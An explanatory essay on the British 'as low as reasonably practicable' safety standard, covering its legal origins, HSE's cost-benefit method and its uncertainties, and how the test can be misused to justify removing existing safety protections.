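# Can cost-benefit analysis justify dropping established safety practice, and how can it be constrained?

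## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" require?

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is the standard of risk control at the centre of British health and safety law. A company whose work puts people in danger must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The standard applies to building sites, chemical plants, offshore platforms and nuclear power stations, mostly through the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It allows companies to decline some precautions because of their cost, and companies can try to extend that argument to dropping precautions that their industry already treats as normal.

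The Act obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, says in its guidelines for inspectors that this phrase and "as low as reasonably practicable" call for the same tests. According to HSE, the choice of phrase matters only in legal proceedings, which have to follow the wording of the particular statute. Some duties in British safety law are absolute, meaning that they carry no such qualification and cost is no defence to a breach.

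The duty falls on the person or organisation that creates the risk, typically an employer, which HSE calls the "duty-holder". Parliament told duty-holders what to achieve and mostly let them choose how. That freedom helps companies try new methods, but it also means somebody has to judge, case by case, how much protection is enough.

### The mine roadway

The accepted meaning of the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. It concerned an unsupported stretch of "travelling road", an underground passage miners use to get to and from work. According to CASCAIDr's short summary of the judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), two sections of the Coal Mines Act 1911 together gave the mine owner an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who broke the duty could escape civil liability only by proving that it had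 not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. The court therefore had to say what an owner would need to prove.

Lawyers still use the answer Lord Justice Asquith gave, which Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, calls the "classic statement". He pictured a pair of scales with the "quantum of risk" on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. If the owner can show a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, he has met his burden. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. HSE says the courts have given little other guidance on what the phrase means.

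Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". A mine owner can nearly always do more to a roof, such as setting the props closer together, swapping timber for steel or, in the end, closing the road, so a duty to do everything possible would have no stopping point short of closure. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for new staff, lists some misreadings that come from forgetting this. Inspectors cannot insist on every conceivable control, nor automatically on the best one available, and an old plant may lawfully fall short of the standard for a new one. People will sometimes get hurt even where the duty-holder has done everything the law requires, since only stopping an activity removes its risk.

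The test also differs from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the monetary value of the harm it should prevent, and usually supports the measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. ALARP requires the duty-holder to adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a machine guard costs £150,000 over its life and should prevent injuries worth £100,000. An ordinary analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the duty-holder would very probably have to fit it, because a cost 50% higher than the benefit is disproportionate, but hardly *grossly* so.

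HSE's examples are extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously justified. There is no formula for the cases in between. Analysts often express the permitted margin as a number, the disproportion factor, but HSE has never fixed one for a given level of risk. Following Tucker, it believes that the margin should widen as the risk rises, though it admits that no authoritative case settles the point. It also has the practical reason that risk estimates are imprecise, and an error in estimating a large risk can leave more deaths uncounted than an error in estimating a small one.

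HSE is more definite about what counts as risk and what counts as cost. Risk covers harm to employees and the public that the duty-holder could reasonably foresee and can do something about. HSE gives extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once. Duty-holders should also assess the system as a whole, because a hazard divided into small enough parts can look trivial in each one. Cost covers installing, running and maintaining the measure, plus any production lost because of it, minus whatever the measure saves. Timing can change the answer, since it may be unreasonable to shut a plant solely to fit a new control but quite reasonable to fit it during a planned maintenance shutdown.

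When judging whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable, HSE excludes both the company's ability to afford it and the financial viability of the project, so that all companies face the same standard. Otherwise a struggling firm could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich one. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, contains the same rule, except that difficulties over priorities, or over having the means to carry out the work, can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble". After a conviction, the court does consider how much the offender can pay when it sets the fine.

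### Who decides, and who has to prove it

The duty-holder makes the initial assessment by identifying the hazards, working out who might be harmed and how, and judging whether its existing precautions are enough. For most work, nobody has to approve this assessment in advance, but some high-hazard activities need the regulator's consent.

Inspectors from the regulator, which is HSE for most hazardous industries and ONR for nuclear sites, then compare what the duty-holder does with what they think the law requires. They can give advice, order improvements, stop dangerous work or start a prosecution. HSE counts more than 300 convictions from its prosecutions in 2024/25, and the courts can impose up to two years in prison and unlimited fines. However, inspectors' views and the ALARP guidelines are only the regulator's interpretation of the law. The guidelines date from 2001, with minor updates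 in 2003, and HSE is now reviewing them. The courts make the final decision, based on all the circumstances of the particular case.

Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The prosecution normally has to prove its case in a criminal trial, but on this issue it need not show that some further measure would have been worth its cost.

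The mine owner in *Edwards* carried the same burden in a civil claim, but an MP, Mr Skeet, objected early on to extending it to criminal charges. *HC Deb 18 February 1975* (1975), from Hansard, Parliament's official record, contains his question, which sought to have the government move the burden to the prosecution. Harold Walker refused on the government's behalf, saying that defendants will already have considered what precautions are practicable because their duty obliges them to. On that reasoning, section 40 requires only an analysis that the company should have made before the accident. It also means that doubt about whether a measure was worth taking counts against the company that did not take it.

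### The three bands of risk

Alongside the ALARP test, HSE sorts risks by size under its tolerability of risk framework. The framework began in 1988 as a method for nuclear power stations, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to work activities in general. A "tolerable" risk is one that society is willing to live with for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. HSE does not treat this as the same thing as an acceptable risk. The boundaries are levels of one person's chance of dying in a year, and the figures for the public apply to people who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society.

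| Band | Workers | Public | What cost may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Normally nothing: the risk must come down or the activity must stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Whether a further measure is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The same question, though the regulator does not usually press for more |

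HSE describes the rule for the top band as one of equity, meaning that nobody should have to bear that much risk, however much the activity benefits others. In the two lower bands, the main consideration is usefulness, and therefore cost. The figures are guidelines, which HSE warns against applying rigidly. It proposes a separate limit for any single major industrial site where one accident could kill many people. Under this limit, an accident killing 50 or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

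HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. These rates are all at most a twelfth of the limit for workers. Some people may face more danger than the averages show, but most industrial risk evidently falls in the range where cost can be considered. There, the outcome depends on whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

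According to ONR, the legal duty is separate from the bands and applies to a risk of any size, including one below one in a million. A duty-holder may have done everything reasonably practicable and still have a risk in the top band, where the regulator will give it the most urgent attention. A duty-holder can also fail to meet the duty when the average risk is below the lowest boundary. In the late 1990s domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below that boundary, but HSE still took firm enforcement action where landlords were skipping simple safety checks and leaving their tenants at greater risk than average.

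### Good practice and the safety case

In most ALARP decisions, inspectors compare the duty-holder's precautions with good practice rather than explicitly weighing risk against cost. HSE defines good practice as the standards of risk control that it has recognised as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. British regulators usually say "relevant good practice", to stress that a standard for one kind of plant may be wrong for another. Whoever set the standard has already weighed risk against cost, so a duty-holder who follows it need not do so again. Good practice is less demanding than best practice, which may go beyond what the law requires. It also differs from common practice, since a poor practice can be common throughout an industry. Good practice has no legal force of its own. ONR calls it a concept of regulatory policy, though one that a court would probably find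 persuasive.

Operators of certain hazardous installations have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At a licensed nuclear site, Licence Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, including the conditions and limits that keep the operation safe. ONR expects the safety case to demonstrate that risks are ALARP, which essentially means explaining what more the operator could do and why it should not do it. Often the operator can do this by showing that its measures match good practice. Where no established practice covers the hazard, it has to set out the options and justify its choice. If the chosen design leaves too much risk, HSE may reject a safety case submitted to it or ask for a different option.

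### Declining, replacing and removing a measure

A duty-holder can cite cost as a reason to decline a new safety measure, replace an old one or remove one altogether. These decisions differ, and it is easy to use an argument that suits one of them for another. All three could arise on the same mine roadway.

Suppose first that the road has never had roof supports and the owner declines to install any. The *Edwards* test fits this decision most directly. The owner compares the road as it stands with the same road with supports, and may refuse to install them only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE therefore starts the comparison from the present situation. An installation still under construction has no useful "present situation", so HSE starts instead from an option it already knows to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and asks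 what more the duty-holder should add.

HSE lets a duty-holder depart from good practice if it can show that the alternative controls the risk at least as effectively. A mine owner who wants to replace the timber props in a road with steel arches, for example, must show that the arches hold the roof at least as well as the props did. Where several options pass the gross disproportion test, HSE expects the duty-holder to choose the one that leaves the least risk, and it will not accept a less protective option because it is significantly cheaper.

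Finally, the owner might take the props out and put nothing in their place. This would save money but raise the risk. Asquith weighed a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it; he did not discuss an owner who gains money by bringing a risk back. HSE allows duty-holders to relax their controls when circumstances change, provided that the new controls still keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. For example, it accepts a relaxation when sound evidence shows that the hazard is significantly less dangerous than people had thought, or when a company that has held itself to a standard above good practice wants to come back down to it. Removing the props to save money, when the roof is as dangerous as before, fits neither example.

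## How is the value of a safety measure calculated, and how far can the result be trusted?

A company that wants to decline a safety measure because of its cost has to put one price on the measure and another on the harm it should prevent. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which inspectors use to review these calculations, gives the rule for comparing the two. The company may rule the measure out only if

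cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

Suppose a fire barrier costs £600,000 and should prevent deaths and injuries worth £100,000. The ratio is 6, so the company must build the barrier if the disproportion factor is 10 and may decline it if the factor is 3. To find the benefit, an analyst takes each kind of casualty in turn, multiplies four numbers and adds up the results:

benefit = number of casualties × value of preventing each one × accidents per year × years of operation

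### HSE's chemical plant

HSE illustrates the arithmetic with a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The plant is expected to run for 25 years, and analysts estimate the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 per year. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing each (2003) | Harm done by one explosion | Expected harm over 25 years |
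|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £37,134,000 | £9,283 |

An explosion would do about £37 million of harm, but the chance of one during the plant's life is only 1 in 4,000. Removing that chance is therefore worth £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, even for an accident this severe, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor, such as 3, which would lower the ceiling to about £28,000.

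HSE offers this as a coarse way of screening measures. A full analysis would also count any environmental damage, the cost of the emergency services, and any evacuation and decontamination. If the measure also reduced another risk, such as workers' exposure to fumes, the company would have to count that reduction.

### The price of a death

Preventing deaths accounts for 72% of the benefit in HSE's example, so the result depends heavily on the value of preventing a fatality. This value applies to small reductions in risk across many people, not to any particular person's life. If a measure cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people, it prevents one death a year on average, though nobody can say whose. HSE's figure comes largely from the Department for Transport's values for road accidents, and it combines the human cost of a death with lost output and medical costs.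 HSE doubles the figure for deaths from cancer.

The figures in the checklist date from 2003. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the trade association for Britain's onshore pipeline operators, puts the current value at about £2.5 million. UKOPA adjusted the round figure of £1 million that HSE used in 2001 for retail price inflation. Starting from the £1,336,800 in HSE's checklist would have given a higher number. The £2.5 million is an industry estimate rather than an official valuation, and UKOPA tells its members to treat it as a minimum. In Ireland, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities advises operators to use at least €3.1 million, at 2022 prices, which it derived from the national roads authority's estimate of the cost of a fatal accident.

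If all four values in HSE's example rose in proportion to UKOPA's figure, the benefit would be about £17,400 and the spending ceiling about £174,000. A company using the 2003 values today would then understate the benefit by nearly half, which is a serious error but one an inspector could easily spot and correct.

### The frequency of an accident

The frequency of the explosion is much harder to check. Suppose the company could remove the risk for £500,000, and everything in HSE's example stays the same except the frequency.

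| Explosions per year | Benefit | Ceiling at a factor of 10 | Cost ÷ benefit for the £500,000 measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £9,283 | £93,000 | 54 | The company may decline it |
| 1 in 10,000 | £93,000 | £930,000 | 5.4 | The company must install it |
| 1 in 1,000 | £930,000 | £9.3 million | 0.54 | Even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it |

Experience at the plant will not show which row is correct, because even if the frequency of explosions is 1 in 1,000 a year, the plant has a better than 97% chance of running for 25 years without one. Analysts instead build up an estimate of the frequency from records of how often pipes, valves and tanks have failed elsewhere, and use their own judgement where there are no records.

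The European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, tested how far such estimates depend on who makes them. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and HSE. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, lorries and a pipeline. All the teams worked from the same documents and could question the staff on a single site visit, after which each used its own methods. Six teams estimated frequencies for a common list of accidents, and the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would need.

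The six estimates differed widely. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, they ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Much of this gap arose because the teams misunderstood the plant. For example, they assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and usage from less than a day a year to continuous. The organisers then gave every team the same lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries, and asked them to recalculate. After this, the highest estimate for the ten-inch pipe was about six times the lowest.

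In the summary of results by Lauridsen and colleagues, the highest estimate was at most 100 times the lowest for seven of the eleven accidents, but between about 250 and 14,000 times the lowest for the other four. They nevertheless conclude that the remaining differences were mostly within a factor of 10 to 100, with one exception. The largest gap was in the estimates for the arm that transfers ammonia from lorries. One team had allowed for lorries moving during unloading and for badly made connections, but it had no data on either, so it guessed. The organisers thought its estimate exceptionally pessimistic. However, the other teams' estimates were lower partly because they considered fewer ways for the arm to fail, so those estimates may equally have been too optimistic.

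The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. One team estimated that if a pressurised tank burst in unfavourable weather, the cloud could reach a concentration lethal to 1% of people as far as 570 metres away. Another put the distance at 3,800 metres. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the same as in HSE's example, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected in a single accident ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most cautious team. If the explosion in HSE's example killed 2,000 people instead of 20, with injuries in proportion, the spending ceiling would rise from £93,000 to £9.3 million.

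A company analysing its own plant should do better than this in some respects. It knows how long its pipes are, and it doesn't have to use the dense population that the ASSURANCE organisers invented around the store to bring out differences between the teams. But most of the disagreement about frequencies that remained after the second round came from which failure data the teams used and what they assumed could go wrong, and a company has to make the same choices.

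The six teams did largely agree on which accidents were the most likely, and all placed a lorry's tank bursting among the least likely. Risk analysis can therefore help a company decide what to tackle first. It can also help the company choose between two ways of preventing the same accident, because an error in the frequency changes both benefits by the same proportion. Ruling a measure out requires a more accurate frequency, because the company has to compare the benefit in pounds with the cost, and an error in the frequency changes only the benefit.

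### What a company may count as cost

Companies usually know more about the cost of a measure than about the accident it would prevent. They also have a reason to overstate the cost, and inspectors look for costs that seem excessive or unrelated to safety. HSE expects the company to price only what is necessary to reduce the risk, so the company cannot use a quotation for a deluxe version. Only costs that the company itself bears count, so it cannot include inconvenience to the public.

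The cost of lost production needs particular care, because the production may only be delayed. Suppose an oil company shuts down a platform for a month to fit a new safety system. The oil stays in the field, and the company can sell it later. HSE therefore lets the company count the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the value of the oil. If a measure permanently slows production, the company can count the continuing loss.

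The company must also subtract any savings from the cost of the measure. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance for major industrial hazards, calls the remainder the "net sacrifice". Subtracting a saving from the cost has a different effect from adding it to the benefit, because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefit. Suppose the factor is 10, and a measure costs £120,000, prevents £10,000 of harm to people and saves an expected £10,000 in rebuilding the plant. If the company subtracts the saving from the cost, the ratio of cost to benefit is 11 and it may decline the measure. If it added the saving to the benefit instead, the ratio would be 6 and it would have to go ahead.

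HSE normally requires the subtraction, except where the plant itself serves a safety purpose, such as treating hazardous waste. It accepts that this exception may tilt the result towards safety. HSE does not require companies to count damage to their reputation or share price, although it notes that these often influence the decision in practice.

### Costs and benefits in the future

A safety measure may take decades to deliver its benefits, so analysts discount future sums, treating a pound next year as worth slightly less than a pound today. The Treasury recommends a rate of 3.5% a year. HSE applies that rate to costs but an effective rate of 1.5% to health and safety benefits, on the view that people value safety more as they grow richer. It assumes that the value of preventing a fatality rises in line with income per head, by about 2% a year above inflation, which offsets most of the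 discount.

In HSE's chemical plant example, discounting at 1.5%, the special rate for safety, reduces the benefit over 25 years from £9,283 to about £7,700. The ordinary rate of 3.5% would reduce it to about £6,100, so the special rate makes the benefit about a quarter larger. The special rate relies on a forecast of economic growth, and the reason for using it would disappear if incomes stopped rising.

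Discounting can make a safety measure look better or worse, depending on when the company pays for it. If the company pays the full cost at the start, discounting reduces the benefit but not the cost, so over 25 years the ratio of cost to benefit rises by about a fifth. If it pays the same amount every year, discounting reduces the cost more than the benefit, and the ratio falls by about a fifth. A company could therefore make a measure with high running costs look worse by not discounting. To prevent this, HSE requires a company that rejects a measure without discounting to show that discounting would not have changed the result. HSE is also wary of any rejection that depends on discounting over more than 50 years.

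### Do forecasts of cost come true?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from the United States, where federal agencies must estimate the cost of a major regulation before issuing it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared the cost forecasts for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules with later studies of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

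Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) explain the method in the working paper that preceded the article, by which time they had applied it to 25 rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's margin of error or, where the forecast was a single figure, within 25% of that figure. They used only the agencies' forecasts, since an industry that opposes a rule may exaggerate its cost.

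Some forecasts were too high because the agencies had not foreseen how firms would adapt. When the government set out to limit sulphur dioxide from power stations, analysts assumed that the cleaning equipment would remove 80 to 85% of the gas, but it typically removed about 95%. Officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers found ways round the problem and destroyed three.

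Other rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. Firms spent far less than forecast on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, for example, mainly because many had not fully complied. In such cases the agency overestimated both the benefit and the cost, so the ratio between them may have been about right. Harrington and colleagues found that the two main federal agencies underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. The exception was rules that relied on economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Regulators overestimated the cost of seven of eight such rules.

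For a single measure at a single plant, the unit cost is probably the better guide, because the company knows how many plants it has and controls whether it carries out the work. These findings therefore give no strong reason to assume that an honest estimate will be too high, but a company that would rather not pay may overestimate. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1980 comparison by the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, in which the Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The data were rough, but even the agency's worst forecast was wrong by a factor of less than three, which is small compared with the disagreements over frequency in the ASSURANCE project.

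Later research has not changed these conclusions much. Morgenstern (2017), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons across nine new case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed studies of 13 environmental rules. Most of the studies covered how firms had complied, and only some covered parts of the unit cost.

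Evidence on whether forecasts of benefits come true is even scarcer. Lutter, in *Regulatory policy*, found only five federal rules for which anyone had later estimated both the costs and a reasonable proxy for the benefits. All five came from the road safety agency, which deals with accidents common enough to count.

### How large a margin for error?

HSE usually expects a company that rejects a measure as too costly to do a sensitivity analysis. The company changes its assumptions, one or several at a time, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. HSE warns that some inputs may vary by a factor of three or more. If the company has not already used the most cautious value, HSE does not find a rejection compelling when the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that range. With a disproportion factor of 10 and inputs that could be wrong by a factor of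 three, the ratio would have to be above 30.

UKOPA's guide gives a worked example with invented figures. An operator could lay protective slabs over 300 metres of a rural pipeline for £375,000, or £9,375 a year over 40 years. The slabs would prevent 0.00037 casualties a year, so they would cost about £25 million per casualty prevented. That is 10.1 times UKOPA's value of preventing a fatality. Replacing the same stretch with thicker pipe would cost £1 million, and the ratio would be 24.9.

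UKOPA recommends a disproportion factor of 10 for members that have not set their own. Using this factor, it considers the thicker pipe unjustifiable and the slabs borderline. It tells the operator to check that the assumptions are cautious, after which the operator may decide against the slabs too.

Small changes to the calculation would decide the borderline case either way. If the value of preventing a fatality were £2.6 million instead of £2.5 million, the ratio for the slabs would fall below 10, and the operator would have to lay them. If the operator discounted the benefits at HSE's rate of 1.5%, which UKOPA's example does not do, the ratio would rise to about 13.6. Even for the thicker pipe, the ratio is only two and a half times the disproportion factor, so an uncertainty of a factor of three would be enough to make HSE doubt the rejection, unless the operator had used cautious inputs.

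The ASSURANCE results suggest that a factor of three is too small for rare accidents. If the highest plausible frequency is 100 times the lowest, a company that uses a figure in the middle could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. By HSE's reasoning, the company would need a ratio above 100 to confidently reject a measure. In the chemical plant example, this would raise the threshold from £93,000 to about £930,000.

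Varying its own assumptions may not show the company how uncertain its answer is. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was significantly narrower than the differences between the teams' results. The company may therefore learn more from a second, independent analysis than from more variations on the first.

HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis, however careful, as the only argument that a risk is ALARP. A company cannot use one to avoid an absolute legal duty or to justify an intolerable risk, and HSE also restricts the use of one to argue against following good practice.

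### Why spend more than the benefit is worth?

There is no fixed disproportion factor, so HSE's nuclear inspectors start from the figures HSE gave in the 1980s to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's inspectors of other major hazards use similar rules of thumb. The Irish regulator does not let gas and petroleum operators reject a measure if the ratio of its cost to its benefit is below 2, and it requires a robust justification for rejecting one if the ratio is below 10.

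All these factors are above 1, which conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this conflict in *ALARP*. With HSE's 2003 values and a factor of 10, a company might have to spend £13.4 million to prevent a death valued at £1.3 million. If the £1.3 million already includes everything that matters about the death, the other £12 million brings no additional benefit.

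The law requires companies to apply a margin because the Court of Appeal chose the words "gross disproportion" in *Edwards*, but that wording does not show that the margin is sensible. People usually defend it by arguing that the estimates are uncertain, that large accidents are especially horrifying, or that the company saves the money while others run the risk.

Uncertain estimates can still be right on average. If they are as likely to be too high as too low, by similar amounts, the errors should roughly cancel out over many decisions. With rare accidents, however, the errors are lopsided. Suppose the true frequency is equally likely to be a tenth of the analyst's estimate, equal to it, or ten times as high. The average of these is 3.7 times the estimate, so an analyst who uses the middle figure understates the expected benefit by a factor of 3.7. If the true frequency could be 100 times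 higher or lower instead, the factor is about 34.

This is a good reason for a large margin, but only where the analyst has used a middle estimate. An analyst who used the average or a cautious figure has already allowed for the problem, and applying the full disproportion factor would allow for it twice. The argument also supports only a small margin for familiar hazards with good statistics, such as injuries from a common machine. Another reason for a margin is that the company does the calculation and gains from a low estimate of the benefit, although an independent check would deal with that more directly.

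The argument from large accidents is that 20 deaths in one explosion are worse than 20 deaths in separate accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the formula that Dutch planning rules use to apply this view. The highest acceptable yearly frequency of an accident is 1 in 1,000 divided by the square of the number of people it kills. An accident that kills ten people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred must be 100 times rarer, at most once in 10 million years.

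A disaster can do damage that a count of the dead leaves out, by emptying a town or overwhelming its hospitals. An analyst can put a value on much of this damage and add it to the measure's benefit, as HSE already asks analysts to do for evacuation and emergency services. That leaves the belief that deaths matter more when they happen together, which the families of people who die one at a time might reasonably object to. Concern about disasters also cannot explain why HSE applied a factor of up to 3 to workers, whose accidents often kill only one person.

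The third defence concerns fairness. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If the chemical company declines a £93,000 measure, it keeps the money, and the people near the plant keep the risk. Requiring the company to spend more than the calculated value of the benefit compensates the people it endangers with extra safety. This seems a sound reason for some margin, but it does not determine how large the margin should be. HSE's figures do not follow this reasoning closely either. HSE suggested a lower factor for members of the public at low risk than for workers, although workers might be expected to have the lowest factor because they are at least paid to be there.

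A related argument is that the value of preventing a fatality applies only to small risks. At HSE's 2003 figure, avoiding a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is worth about £13. Many people might accept that sum to run such a risk once, but far fewer would accept £134,000 to run a 1 in 10 risk. This fits HSE's view that the factor should rise with the risk. But even the limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, is 100 times smaller than 1 in 10, and the effect at that level is probably too slight to justify a factor of 3, let alone 10.

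The case for a large factor is therefore strongest when a severe accident is rare, its frequency is very uncertain and the analyst has used a middle estimate. A company that wants to use a smaller factor should be able to show that it has already allowed for the chance that the accident is much more likely than it thinks.

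## How can the same test be used to remove a protection already in place?

The calculations so far concern measures a company has not yet bought. In reverse ALARP, a company uses the same comparison to justify removing or weakening a measure it already has or that its regulator expects.

The argument for using the same test to remove a protection looks strong. One of two otherwise identical chemical plants might have a water curtain, a line of sprays that stops leaking gas from spreading, while the other has never had one. If a curtain costs grossly more than the harm it would prevent, the second plant may lawfully do without it. On this argument, the first company should be free to remove its curtain, because the law already allows people to live beside a plant without one. A ban on removal would treat two equally dangerous plants differently because of their history, and would penalise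 the company that had done more than it needed to. Other companies might hesitate to try a new precaution if they could never withdraw it. HSE's rule on changed circumstances also seems to support the argument, because a company may relax its controls if the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable, and HSE sets no separate test for removal.

### What the argument leaves out

The two plants differ because the first company has already paid for its curtain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a curtain costs £300,000 to install and £5,000 a year to run for 20 years, and prevents £1,500 of harm a year. For the company without one, the total cost is £400,000 and the benefit £30,000, a ratio of about 13. If the disproportion factor is 10, this company may decline the curtain. The company that already has one can save only the running costs of £100,000 over the same period. Its ratio under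 the same test is 3.3, so it must keep the curtain. A company that includes the £300,000 in its case for removal is counting money it cannot get back.

This answer works for equipment that is expensive to install and cheap to run. It doesn't work for measures that are mostly labour, such as inspections, because the company can save nearly the whole cost by stopping. It also fails when equipment breaks, because the company has to pay again to repair it.

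A company that wants to drop a safety measure must show either that something relevant has changed or that it never needed the measure. If the law required an inspection programme when the company introduced it, and the hazard, the cost and the number of people exposed are all the same today, the test will give the same result.

Removing a protection also faces a legal objection, because the duty is to reduce risk and *Edwards* did not deal with money saved by reintroducing one. The company might reply that it makes the sacrifice again every year it pays for the measure. That is a fair point about a continuing duty, but it helps the company little because it must still prove gross disproportion. With a factor of 10, it would have to save more than £10 for every £1 of harm it reintroduced.

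The result depends on the baseline, the situation from which the company measures costs and benefits. HSE uses the present situation. While the curtain is working, the baseline includes it, and removing it counts as an increase in risk. Once the company has let the curtain break, the baseline is a plant without one, and a replacement looks like a new measure at full price. A company could therefore improve its case by neglecting its equipment. ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), a guideline from Australia's national rail safety regulator, partly addresses this problem by calling for a comprehensive risk assessment before an operator removes a control.

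A company can gain the same advantage before a plant opens by leaving a measure out of the design, then arguing that adding it to the finished plant would cost too much. The *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* (2013), which Ireland's Commission for Energy Regulation (now the Commission for Regulation of Utilities) wrote for petroleum operators, rules out this argument when an operator discovers soon after construction that it missed something a good design process would normally have included. The regulator then normally expects the operator to add that measure or one that reduces the risk by a similar amount.

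### Two measures against the same harm

A company can also shift the baseline by adding a measure. In an invented example, the disproportion factor is 3 and a hazard causes £20,000 of harm a year. Measure A costs £40,000 a year and prevents all of the harm. Measure B costs £5,000 a year and would prevent 80% of it on its own.

| Measures in place | Yearly cost | Yearly harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
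| None | £0 | £20,000 |
| A only | £40,000 | £0 |
| B only | £5,000 | £4,000 |
| A and B | £45,000 | £0 |

If the company assesses A first, the ratio of cost to benefit is 2, so it must install A. B then has no harm left to prevent, and the company may decline it. If the company assesses B first, the ratio is about 0.3, so it must install B. A can then prevent only the remaining £4,000 of harm, so its ratio is 10 and the company may decline it. People are left with either £4,000 of harm a year or none, depending only on the order of assessment.

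Suppose the company already has A. It has no safety reason to buy B, which adds nothing while A is working. But once it has spent £5,000 on B, A's ratio rises from 2 to 10 and A no longer appears worth keeping. Removing A saves the company £35,000 a year overall, and a fifth of the original harm returns. A factor of 10 would only just prevent the removal, because the ratio has to exceed the factor. If A cost £41,000 instead of £40,000, its ratio would exceed 10 and the test would allow the company to remove it.

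The company could defend the outcome on economic grounds, because B alone has the lowest total of the four options, at £9,000 a year in cost and remaining harm. But an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would never have supported A, which costs twice as much as the harm it prevents. A was required because the law demands more than such an analysis would, and the company has avoided that extra requirement by splitting one decision into two.

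The result also depends heavily on the estimate that B prevents 80% of the harm. A's ratio is 20 if B prevents 90%, and 5 if B prevents 60%. The company has probably run A for years and may have little experience of B, so the figure it knows least about has a large effect on whether it can drop A.

HSE requires a company to choose the option with the least remaining risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. This rule would avoid the problem because HSE compares every option with the same present situation. If the plant is unprotected, A has a ratio of 2 and leaves no harm, so the company must install A. HSE would refuse B alone, which is significantly cheaper but less protective. If the company already has A, the present situation includes it, and swapping A for B would increase the risk.

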